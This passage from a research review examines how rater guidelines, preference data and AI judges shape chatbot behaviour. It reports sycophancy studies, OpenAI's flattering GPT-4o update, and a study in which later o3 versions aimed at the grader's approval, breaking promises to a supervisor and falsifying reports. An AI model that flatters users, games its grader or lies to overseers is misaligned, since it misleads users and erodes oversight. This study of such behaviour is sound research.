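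People who take these jobs may not be typical of their professions. According to Bianet, they include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A lawyer with plenty of clients has less reason to apply. Requirements for degrees and fluent English would also narrow the range of backgrounds. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* warns that raters' culture and experience can drastically change their subjective preferences.

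A specialist may have no more independence than a crowd rater. If a doctor has to pass a test of the developer's gold items and then follow its guidelines on warmth and refusals, the doctor's medical knowledge may affect the chatbot's factual claims while the developer still determines its tone. The developer could then truthfully advertise that doctors had rated its chatbot, and users might wrongly assume that the chatbot's tone reflected medical opinion.

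If developers split the rating into dimensions, as Coyne recommends, specialists could judge only correctness, and a broad sample could choose among the correct responses. Datasets such as Community Alignment could supply those choices. Correctness and preference won't always be easy to separate. For example, a warning about a drug interaction may annoy most users, but a doctor may know that the answer is unsafe without it.

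## Which traits of trained models have been traced to raters?

People have blamed raters for chatbots' flattery, their long answers full of bullet points, their pet words such as "delve" and their political slant. To trace a trait to raters, researchers would have to show that raters prefer it, that a reward model learns the preference, and that training on the reward makes the trait more common. The evidence is most complete for length and formatting. Studies of flattery cover some of these steps, studies of pet words rely on stand-ins for the original raters, and the case for political slant is mostly inference. Almost all of the evidence concerns what raters prefer rather than the guidelines or training behind those preferences.

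### Flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. The assistants were more positive about a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. They often backed down from correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

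To find out whether raters had rewarded sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness data that Anthropic's raters produced for its 2022 assistant. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding the others constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though raters also rewarded truthfulness. No feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

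The team also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2. As they pushed responses towards higher scores, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They then made a second version by adding an explicit request for the truth to the conversation the model scored. The responses this version scored highest were more truthful than those the ordinary version scored highest, so the ordinary version must sometimes have scored flattering responses above truthful ones. But the reward model was trained only partly on human judgments, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from raters.

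Agreeing with a user isn't always flattery, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used an AI grader to judge how valid each user's claim was and how far each response agreed with it. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The team applied it to Anthropic's 2022 data, to votes by users of Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing models) and to Community Alignment. The fourth row of the table is calculated from the first and third.

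| | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more with the user | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| More agreeable response won, leaving out ties | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| First row minus third row, for invalid moral or interpersonal claims only | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

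The first two groups favoured agreement equally often when the responses differed. The last row is more worrying because it covers cases where a good response would disagree with the user, such as when a user wrongly insists that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault. In these cases, Arena users strongly preferred agreement, Anthropic's raters hardly preferred it, and Community Alignment's participants leaned slightly against it.

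Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedure explains part of this. Arena users may simply pick the response they like, Anthropic asked its raters to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment may have made people think more about values. If that is right, a developer could reduce flattery by changing what it asks raters to do. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, candidate responses and raters' countries, so the comparison can't isolate the procedure's effect.

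Rewarding agreement could teach a model to flatter users even when the agreement is justified. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will reward responses that agree with them, and the model may learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

Another of the team's experiments comes closer to testing guidelines, although it used an AI judge instead of human raters. The judge scored a small language model's responses under rubrics that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. After training, the rubrics that emphasized these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The effect is modest, given that the researchers had searched for 20 values likely to make the judge favour flattery. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

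### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

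These judgments came from people with no guidelines, qualification test or practice round. They were rating answers to their own questions, and some would naturally enjoy being told they were right. OpenAI's account doesn't say what the main signal consisted of. It could have included raters' preferences, AI judges, written rules or all of these, so the account doesn't establish that guided raters had been restraining the model and that unguided users removed that restraint.

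OpenAI called its account an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Still, the company could inspect the training, and the Arena figures also suggest that users reward unwarranted agreement. The case provides fairly good evidence that unguided feedback can encourage flattery, but little evidence of how much guidance helps.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI ended up treating users' approval as evidence it could overrule rather than an authority it had to obey.

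### Length and formatting

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced response length from preference data to reward model to trained model. Only one of their three datasets, the comparisons OpenAI collected for WebGPT, came from paid raters. The second used votes on answers at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the third used automatically generated preferences. The table gives lengths in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

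| | WebGPT raters | Stack Exchange votes | Automatic preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one. But the reward model trained on their choices gave scores that closely tracked length, and the language model trained with it more than doubled the length of its answers. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs. The models were confident mainly about pairs in which raters had preferred the longer response, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which raters had preferred the shorter one. A weak tendency among raters can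 therefore become a strong one in the reward model if it is easier to learn than anything else in the data.

For WebGPT, 98% of the gain in reward came from longer answers. When a formula that rewarded only a target length replaced the reward model, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on the learned reward.

The researchers also removed pairs until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. With the Stack Exchange votes, this eliminated the correlation between length and reward. The trained model then wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and AI judges preferred them to answers from the model trained on all the votes. This tests whether preference data affects length, although the votes came from website visitors. Balancing the WebGPT data produced a reward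 model barely more accurate than guessing. With the automatic preferences, the correlation hardly fell, so imbalanced data can't fully explain it.

WebGPT's raters favoured longer responses even though OpenAI checked their work, so close supervision doesn't necessarily remove a preference for length. It shouldn't always remove that preference, because a longer answer to a factual question may contain more of what the user needs.

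Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, added a formatting preference to training data and measured how strongly a reward model learned it. They started with pairs labelled by GPT-4 and removed every response that contained a list. They then added a few pairs in which the two responses were the same except that the preferred one used a list. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up just 0.14% of the data, at most about a hundred pairs, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%.

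Language models trained with these reward models used more bold text and lists. The increase was larger when training repeatedly generated and scored new responses than when it did so only once.

This experiment tests every step after the rater's judgment. The planted pairs gave an unusually clear signal, though. Real responses usually differ in many ways at once, so a hundred ordinary pairs would probably teach a model much less. A guideline to prefer lists for step-by-step instructions might apply to few comparisons and still have a noticeable effect, particularly if the responses were otherwise alike.

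Zhang and colleagues found that winning responses in about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Human voters and GPT-4 both favoured bold text and lists, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

### Favourite words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, from before and after preference training. Both continued the same 9,853 summaries of medical papers from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often and "underscore" about 29 times as often. The multiple for "nuanced" is very rough, because the earlier version used that word only once or twice. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and it used all but one of them more often than the summaries' human-written endings did.

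The researchers didn't have the preference data behind Llama, so they imitated the rating task. They had the later version write many summaries and picked 30 pairs in which the two summaries were similar in length, but one contained many of the suspect words and the other few. They then recruited 400 people from countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and elsewhere in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. They excluded about half for failing attention checks, rushing or judging too few pairs. The rest preferred the summary with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

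This result could easily be chance, although Juzek and Ward call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave up to 20. They support it with a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they report a test of the preference rate against zero when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only 1.5 standard errors above an even split.

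The experiment also fails to explain the rise of "nuanced", the word that increased most. When the summary with more suspect words contained "nuanced", participants chose that summary only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. They didn't test "delve", because they had removed summaries containing the best-known AI words.

A small preference could still matter if training amplified it. In the ideal case described earlier, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10, and training with a penalty strength β of 0.1 would multiply the odds of the wordier version by about 2.6. That is a large effect for such a slight preference, but far below 84. Unless Llama's raters liked particular words much more than these participants did, something else must have contributed.

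The link to raters is inferred, and it concerns people who had no guidelines beyond being asked which version they preferred overall. Juzek and Ward mention that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. If so, raters with more time or knowledge of the subject might choose differently, which a developer could test.

The evidence is even thinner for sentence patterns. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses chatbots' habit of denying one description to stress another. It names RLHF as probably the decisive cause but acknowledges that this is an inference. It extrapolates from research on single words and doesn't compare models before and after preference training.

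### Political and cultural leaning

Research on political leaning usually examines a finished model or a reward model, and seldom includes the raters' own opinions. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that every open reward model tested favoured left-leaning statements over right-leaning ones in its scores.

After finding that reward models trained on people's preferences favoured left-leaning statements, researchers trained others on datasets about truthfulness, leaving out explicitly political content. Eleven of the twelve still favoured left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further. Raters' political opinions can't easily explain this lean, which might come from the base model or from some association between the factual statements and left-leaning language.

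*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a different explanation. It argues that the usual goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness rest on assumptions that strongly correlate with left-leaning principles. If so, even conservative raters who applied these goals faithfully could produce a left-leaning model, and the cause would be the guidelines rather than the raters' politics. This argument is conceptual, and testing it would require an experiment in which raters of different politics apply the same guidelines.

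xAI's worked examples pointed raters the other way, as described earlier. The leaked documents don't show how much Grok's answers changed because of them. To trace a political lean to raters, researchers would need to know the raters' politics, their choices on political prompts and the answers of a model trained on those choices.

### Models that aim at the grader's approval

A model may learn to work out what its grader scores highly and produce that, which is a more general trait than a tendency to use lists or flattery. The grader is whatever process scores the model's responses, such as a reward model or an automatic test.

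*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one coding style and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If both copies adopt the style their grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The team chose matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, because neither option is better.

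They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided with the grader more often, whether the documents described it as in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these instead, the results changed much less from version to version.

The method also worked for honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but breaking the promise would help it finish the job.

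| Documents' description | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

A second task, which tempted models to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues point out that all the evidence of an increase comes from one training run that included no safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The grader in the documents was a program that scored code. The study therefore doesn't show that a released chatbot tries to please human raters.

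If chatbots do learn to aim at raters' approval, the standard raters apply matters more. In a model that only picks up habits, a flaw in raters' judgments produces a particular fault, such as overly long answers. A model that aims at approval could exploit the same flaw in situations no rater ever saw. For example, if raters are told to reward accuracy but have too little time to check sources, such a model would do best by writing answers that look accurate to someone in a hurry.

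A better standard would help, since the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. But its honesty depended on that belief. A model that seeks approval can behave identically to one that shares the developer's aims as long as the grader rewards the right things, so high scores from well-trained raters don't show which kind of model earned them.

### Rival explanations

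For flattery, length, pet words and politics, raters are one suspect among several.

A reward model can inherit leanings from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

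The team then trained its own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. In one run, the difference between the two families narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Overcoming most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more in these experiments, more than twice the size of HelpSteer3. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same contrast in their word probabilities before any preference training. One-word answers are a narrow test, but two developers could buy the same labels and get reward models with different values.

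**Prompts and candidate responses.** Raters can choose only among the responses they see, so if both flatter the user equally, raters who dislike flattery can't penalize it. Singhal and colleagues reversed the effect on length in the Stack Exchange data by leaving out some of the pairs, without changing anyone's vote.

**Demonstrations.** Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate good responses, which OpenAI says may come from people or from existing models. The model can pick up a habit from those responses even if raters are indifferent to it. In OpenAI's early summarization work, a model that first imitated human summaries copied far fewer whole sentences than one that didn't. Juzek and Ward's later Llama version was also trained to imitate responses. They consider this training an unlikely cause of the overused words, but their comparison can't rule it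 out.

Training can push a model too far towards high rewards, so developers limit this over-optimization by penalizing departures from the starting model. When Singhal and colleagues tripled that penalty in the WebGPT experiment, answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, with the same raters and the same reward model. The raters' preference may explain why answers got longer, but the size of the increase also depends on the penalty.

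Some flattery may also arise after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. A chatbot's flattery may therefore result from stored personal details as well as from preference data.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies varied rater training and then measured the effect on a language model. An experiment could do so by randomly dividing one pool of raters into three groups. The first would get no guidelines, the second only guidelines, and the third the same guidelines plus practice with feedback. The researchers would keep everyone's labels, including those of raters who failed the gold items. They could then drop those raters in a separate analysis to see how much selecting raters adds to the effect of training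 them.

Everything else would have to be the same for all three groups:

| Rival explanation | How the experiment would deal with it |
|---|---|
| Base model | Train reward models from at least two base models on each group's labels |
| Prompts and candidate responses | Give every group the same pairs, including some where the user is wrong and some where the longer response is worse |
| Demonstrations | Start reinforcement learning from the same language models for every group, and measure the traits before it begins |
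| Over-optimization | Train at several penalty strengths, and compare groups at the same strength |

Using two base models and three penalty strengths requires training six reward models and eighteen language models. The researchers should also repeat some of the training runs, because two runs on identical labels can differ by chance.

Each of the two groups would also need about 4,400 independent labels to give an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 53% between them, at the usual 5% significance level. Labels aren't independent when each rater gives many of them or when raters train together, so the real number would be higher. Far fewer labels would be enough to detect the effect of a guideline as forceful as the one in the rice example.

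## Do rater guidelines still matter when AI models do the judging?

AI judges now make many of the comparisons that human raters used to make. The developer puts its written standard and the responses to be compared in the judge's prompt. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this method a cornerstone of evaluating and developing safer AI.

Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI judges. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset by having 65 language models answer each prompt. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 2,080 judgments per prompt, so they kept five answers and had GPT-4 compare those. Their dataset has 27,715 prompts, while the human-ranked Chinese dataset they compare it with has 3,725.

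GPT-4 scored each answer for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, and the answer with the higher average won. This scoring rule is a guideline, even though no human rater read it, and it gives clarity as much weight as correctness. Jin and colleagues concede that equal weighting might not suit medical questions.

A judge's instructions can change its verdicts a lot. *SoundnessBench* (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 judge whether research proposals were sound and compared its verdicts with experts' labels. With a standard prompt, the model recognized every strong proposal but only 5.4% of the weak ones. With a prompt the researchers call "aggressive", it caught 55.6% of the weak proposals but recognized only 74.4% of the strong ones. The model and the proposals stayed the same, so the prompt caused the shift, though this is just one model and no longer a recent one.

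People still write the standard, label a reference set and check the AI judge's verdicts against it. Clinicians, for example, wrote the criteria for responses to users with psychosis, and the calibration sessions described in *Thomson* prepare people to label reference sets. Some projects mix human and AI roles. Skywork-Reward-V2 gave its AI judges the same guidelines as its human raters, and the Tencent team used raters' preferences to train a model that writes rubrics.

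Fewer people now do this work, so each one can have more influence. One rater out of 40 who dislikes warnings affects about a fortieth of the labels, but a person with the same dislike who writes the AI judge's prompt can affect all of them.

### From a guideline to a score

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, give formulas for turning a rubric into a training reward. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and "yes", "part" and "no" count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric score is the weighted average of these values. The judge also gives the whole response a score out of ten, which the developer divides by ten. The reward is then:

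(rubric score + α × overall score) / (1 + α)

The number α sets how much the overall score counts. The table applies this formula, with α = 1, to the earlier question about cooked rice. The developer based two of the three criteria on the guideline to prefer responses that warn of a risk. The weights and verdicts are invented.

| | Weight | Plain answer | Cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a correct number of days | 5 | Yes | Yes |
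| Warns about food poisoning | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to avoid it | 2 | No | Part |
| Rubric score | | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Overall score | | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Reward | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The judge rated the plain answer higher overall, but the cautious one earns the higher reward. The plain answer would earn more only if α were above 2. Weng and colleagues gradually lower α during reinforcement learning, which would widen the cautious answer's lead.

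When a prompt contains a requirement that a program can check, the average also includes the share of those checks that the response passes, weighted the same as the rubric score. If the user had asked for a single sentence and only the plain answer complied, the plain answer would receive a reward of 0.80 and the cautious one 0.53. A developer who cared most about safety might not have expected a length limit to affect the reward more than a warning does.

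In the actual project, GPT-5 wrote the rubrics from the prompts alone, and the researchers used no human preference labels. Their own standard influenced the rubrics through the template, which specified what kind of criteria GPT-5 should write. The template favoured criteria that still distinguish between broadly acceptable responses. Such criteria are useful for training, but taste is also likely to matter most in them.

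The method improved one judge's score on a newer version of RewardBench from 80.0 to 85.1. It also raised the average scores of four language models by 4.7 to 8.7 points on tests of writing and following instructions. These gains don't show whether the rubrics made the models more cautious or more direct. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, adding up answers to separate questions made people's verdicts harsher. Rubrics are designed to add up answers in this way, so developers should check whether they also make AI judges harsher.

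### Fitting a judge to a spread of opinion

Most AI judges learn to give one verdict per comparison, usually the majority's. If 60% of people prefer the plain answer, the judge picks it, and the resulting data omit the other 40%'s preference. Li and colleagues instead train a judge to estimate what share of a chosen population would prefer each response.

When a developer has many labels for each pair, the judge can learn to reproduce the observed share. When there is only one label per pair, Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning with this reward:

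1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the judge's stated probability that a person prefers response B, and y is 1 if the recorded person preferred B and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. A judge that always answers 100% gets an average reward of 0.70, and one that always answers 50% gets 0.75. Answering 70% gets the highest average, 0.79. The judge is therefore rewarded most for stating the true share, even though it is scored against only one person's choice on each pair.

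The researchers compared the two methods using 50,000 labels each, training one judge on 5,000 pairs with ten labels per pair and the other on 50,000 pairs with one label per pair. The table gives results for Gemma 2, a small Google model. Temperature scaling is a simpler fix that adjusts all of a model's confidence levels using one number.

| Method | Mean squared error | Agreement with the majority |
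|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained judge for a probability | 0.126 | 77.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% |
| Training on ten labels per pair | 0.097 | 83.1% |
| Training on one label per pair | 0.076 | 87.1% |

For a fixed budget, covering more pairs worked better than collecting more opinions on each. But the best judge's error of 0.076 still means it typically missed the true share by about 28 percentage points. The researchers estimated each share from ten labels, so chance explains some of that gap, but not most of it. Temperature scaling also did slightly better on a standard measure of statistical calibration.

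The larger problem is that the opinions came from another AI model, not from people. Few datasets have enough human labels per pair, so Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label both the training data and the main test set while playing randomly chosen personas. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can learn a given spread of opinion, but it can't show that the spread resembles any human population's. On a separate dataset with human labels, the Gemma judge agreed with people 73.2% of the time, more than GPT-4 did, but that test measured which response people preferred, not how divided they were.

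If a judge is trained on human labels, rater training would help determine what it learns. In the rice example, a perfectly fitted judge would estimate support for the plain answer at 60% if trained on labels from untrained raters, and at 15% if trained on labels from raters who followed the guideline.

### Do judges that agree get it right?

To check their AI labels, Jin and colleagues had six AI models and three PhD students with an interest in computer science judge the same 300 pairs of responses. The averages below are calculated from the agreement rates they report for each pair of judges.

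| Who is compared | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 76.7% | 80.0% | 78.4% |
| A student and an AI judge | 74.3% | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| Two AI judges | 89.6% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

The AI judges may simply have made fewer mistakes. If each pair has one right answer and everyone errs independently, the students' agreement implies that each was right about 88% of the time, and the AI judges' agreement implies about 96%. A student and an AI judge should then agree on about 85% of pairs, which is close to the observed 82.9%.

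That doesn't rule out shared bias. If students and AI judges all favoured longer answers, the calculation would count that preference as correct. A bias shared only among the AI judges would make them agree with students less often than predicted. The two-point shortfall could be a small sign of such a bias, but 300 pairs are too few to tell. There are other reasons to suspect such biases. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 favoured emojis and links when human voters didn't.

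The procedure also made agreement easier for the AI judges, because they scored four named qualities while the students picked a winner or declared a tie. Students who differed about when to call a tie would have agreed less often even if they had similar tastes. A fairer test would give people and models the same instructions and include pairs with known errors, as Wu and Aji did when they tested crowd raters and experts.

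### Different judges, same rule

*SpecEval* tested how AI judges apply rules that developers have published. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents, and checked a small sample of the prompts by hand. Three AI judges then decided whether responses from 16 models complied with the statements. For each response, the judges saw the statement being tested, examples of responses that followed it, and examples of responses that broke it.

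The AI judges still differed in strictness. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was relatively lenient and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 relatively harsh, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was harsher on Anthropic's models. The Google and OpenAI judges slightly favored their own responses when applying their own company's rules. A company that reports how often its model follows its rules could therefore improve the figure by choosing a more lenient judge.

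Concrete rules caused less trouble. Under OpenAI's document, refusals should usually be one sentence long and never preachy, which the researchers found straightforward to judge. A rule about preventing imminent harm was harder to judge. Models were supposed to try to prevent harm in dangerous situations, but also to admit their lack of expertise and give only generic advice. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the judge marked them all as breaking the rule, although CPR could save the person's life.

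The researchers criticize the judge for following the rule's wording over its purpose, and OpenAI for the wording itself. The second criticism seems stronger, because a careful human rater might have reached the same verdict. But a rater could have asked a supervisor whether OpenAI meant to penalize CPR instructions. OpenAI's summarization team had a chat room and office hours for such questions. An AI judge that returns a verdict without asking doesn't alert the developer to a badly worded rule, so someone has to read the judge's explanations.

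### Judgments that are hard for experts

AI judges do worst where experts struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

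The models had seen the researchers' rubric, and most did better with it, but they didn't follow all of it. Each proposal answered a question about safety research, and the rubric told researchers to judge the idea itself, not how well it answered the question. In pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied on fit to the question 42% of the time. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

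The experts' labels also deserve scrutiny, because the researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time before discussion. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised this to 68%. Without the filter, agreement after discussion was 49%. Agreement rose only for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about, from 59% to 68%, and each of those figures rests on about 70 comparisons.

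The team then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. One researcher supplied about 40% of the final labels, so a model that learned to predict them well might partly be learning that person's taste.

Researchers gave several reasons for disagreeing. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Better procedures could fix many of these disagreements. In another 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. A guideline could make them use the same weights, but it wouldn't show which weights lead to better research.

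A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. This is a fair criticism of the 60% and 77% figures as measures of ability. The labels also reflect only what researchers expected to be valuable, because nobody carried out the proposed projects.

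Models can do much better when experiments determine the right answer. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design and interpret a series of AI experiments on eight research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same results. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a model's disagreement with experts' preferences as proof of poor research judgment.

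### Sending experts to the disputed cases

When experts have limited time, a developer can use disagreement between AI judges to choose what the experts review. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tried this with transcripts of tutoring sessions. Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling each remark by a tutor or student. The researchers had six language models apply the earliest version to 6,595 remarks, then picked out those on which the models disagreed most.

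They then tested three ways for experts to help improve the codebook. In each case, a language model drafted the new rules.

| How the codebook was revised | AI labels matching the experts' |
|---|---|
| Experts revised it over six months | 57.8% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and explained why | 64.9% |

The third way was to have experts edit a model's proposed changes. Labelling disputed cases worked best, perhaps because experts find it easier to judge a case than to state a rule. That would fit Lin and colleagues' suggestion that expert judgment is partly tacit. Two automatic methods that used no expert answers made the codebook worse.

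The comparison somewhat exaggerates the time saved. The experts already knew the task, so their explanations may have drawn on lessons from the six months of work the new method was supposed to replace. The test also measured how well language models applied each codebook, and human raters might have done better with the experts' version. It did not involve preferences between chatbot responses, where experts may disagree about the right label.

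A developer who used this method for preference data would also need to check some cases where the judges agree. If every judge penalized CPR instructions, for instance, no disagreement would bring the rule to an expert's attention. Random checks can catch such errors: if the judges share a mistake on 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. The expert who reviews it still has to recognize the mistake, which may be difficult for someone who learned the task from the same guidelines.

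## What can be recovered about rater practice from the preference data alone?

Some developers have published preference data, and researchers have tried to infer from it the standard that raters applied. They can often describe the pattern in the choices fairly well, but it is much harder to tell whether guidelines, selection or something else produced it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of any record in a preference dataset as a product of three terms:

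P(prompt) × P(responses given the prompt) × P(choice given the prompt and responses)

Guidelines, tests and calibration mainly affect the last term, but a simple count of which responses won depends on all three. An analyst who sees that cautious responses usually won therefore also has to check which responses they were compared with.

### What raters had to choose between

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted preference data by the human values involved. They drew seven categories from the philosophical literature, including information seeking, empathy and justice. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's 2022 data by hand, and the team trained a classifier on those labels. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and found 84% correct, though it was less reliable on empathy and well-being. The table shows the share of each dataset that the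 classifier put in three of the categories.

| | Anthropic, preferred responses | Anthropic, rejected responses | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that these datasets neglect social and civic values. But the preferred and rejected responses have almost the same profile, so the classifier can't be detecting much of what raters rewarded. It seems to record mostly the subject of the conversation. For example, it labels a request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccination as information seeking, whichever reply the rater preferred. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each example, so in longer conversations it may not have processed the final responses, which are the only part that differs.

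Knowing what the conversations are about is still useful. If hardly any of them concern justice, the data can't teach a model much about it, however well the developer trained its raters.

To represent how the two responses in a pair differ, Movva and colleagues convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then describes each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model names each feature after comparing pairs in which it is strong, and another model checks the name on 300 further pairs.

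Even without the raters' choices, the responses they were shown can reveal which preferences they had no chance to express. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked participants to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses reflecting diverse values, so its responses differ more in content.

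### Rules that would reproduce the choices

Movva and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. The features predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a short list of readable features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, so these figures are little evidence of how raters treated accuracy.

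Some Community Alignment participants wrote down why they chose a response. At least one feature active in the pair matched the stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

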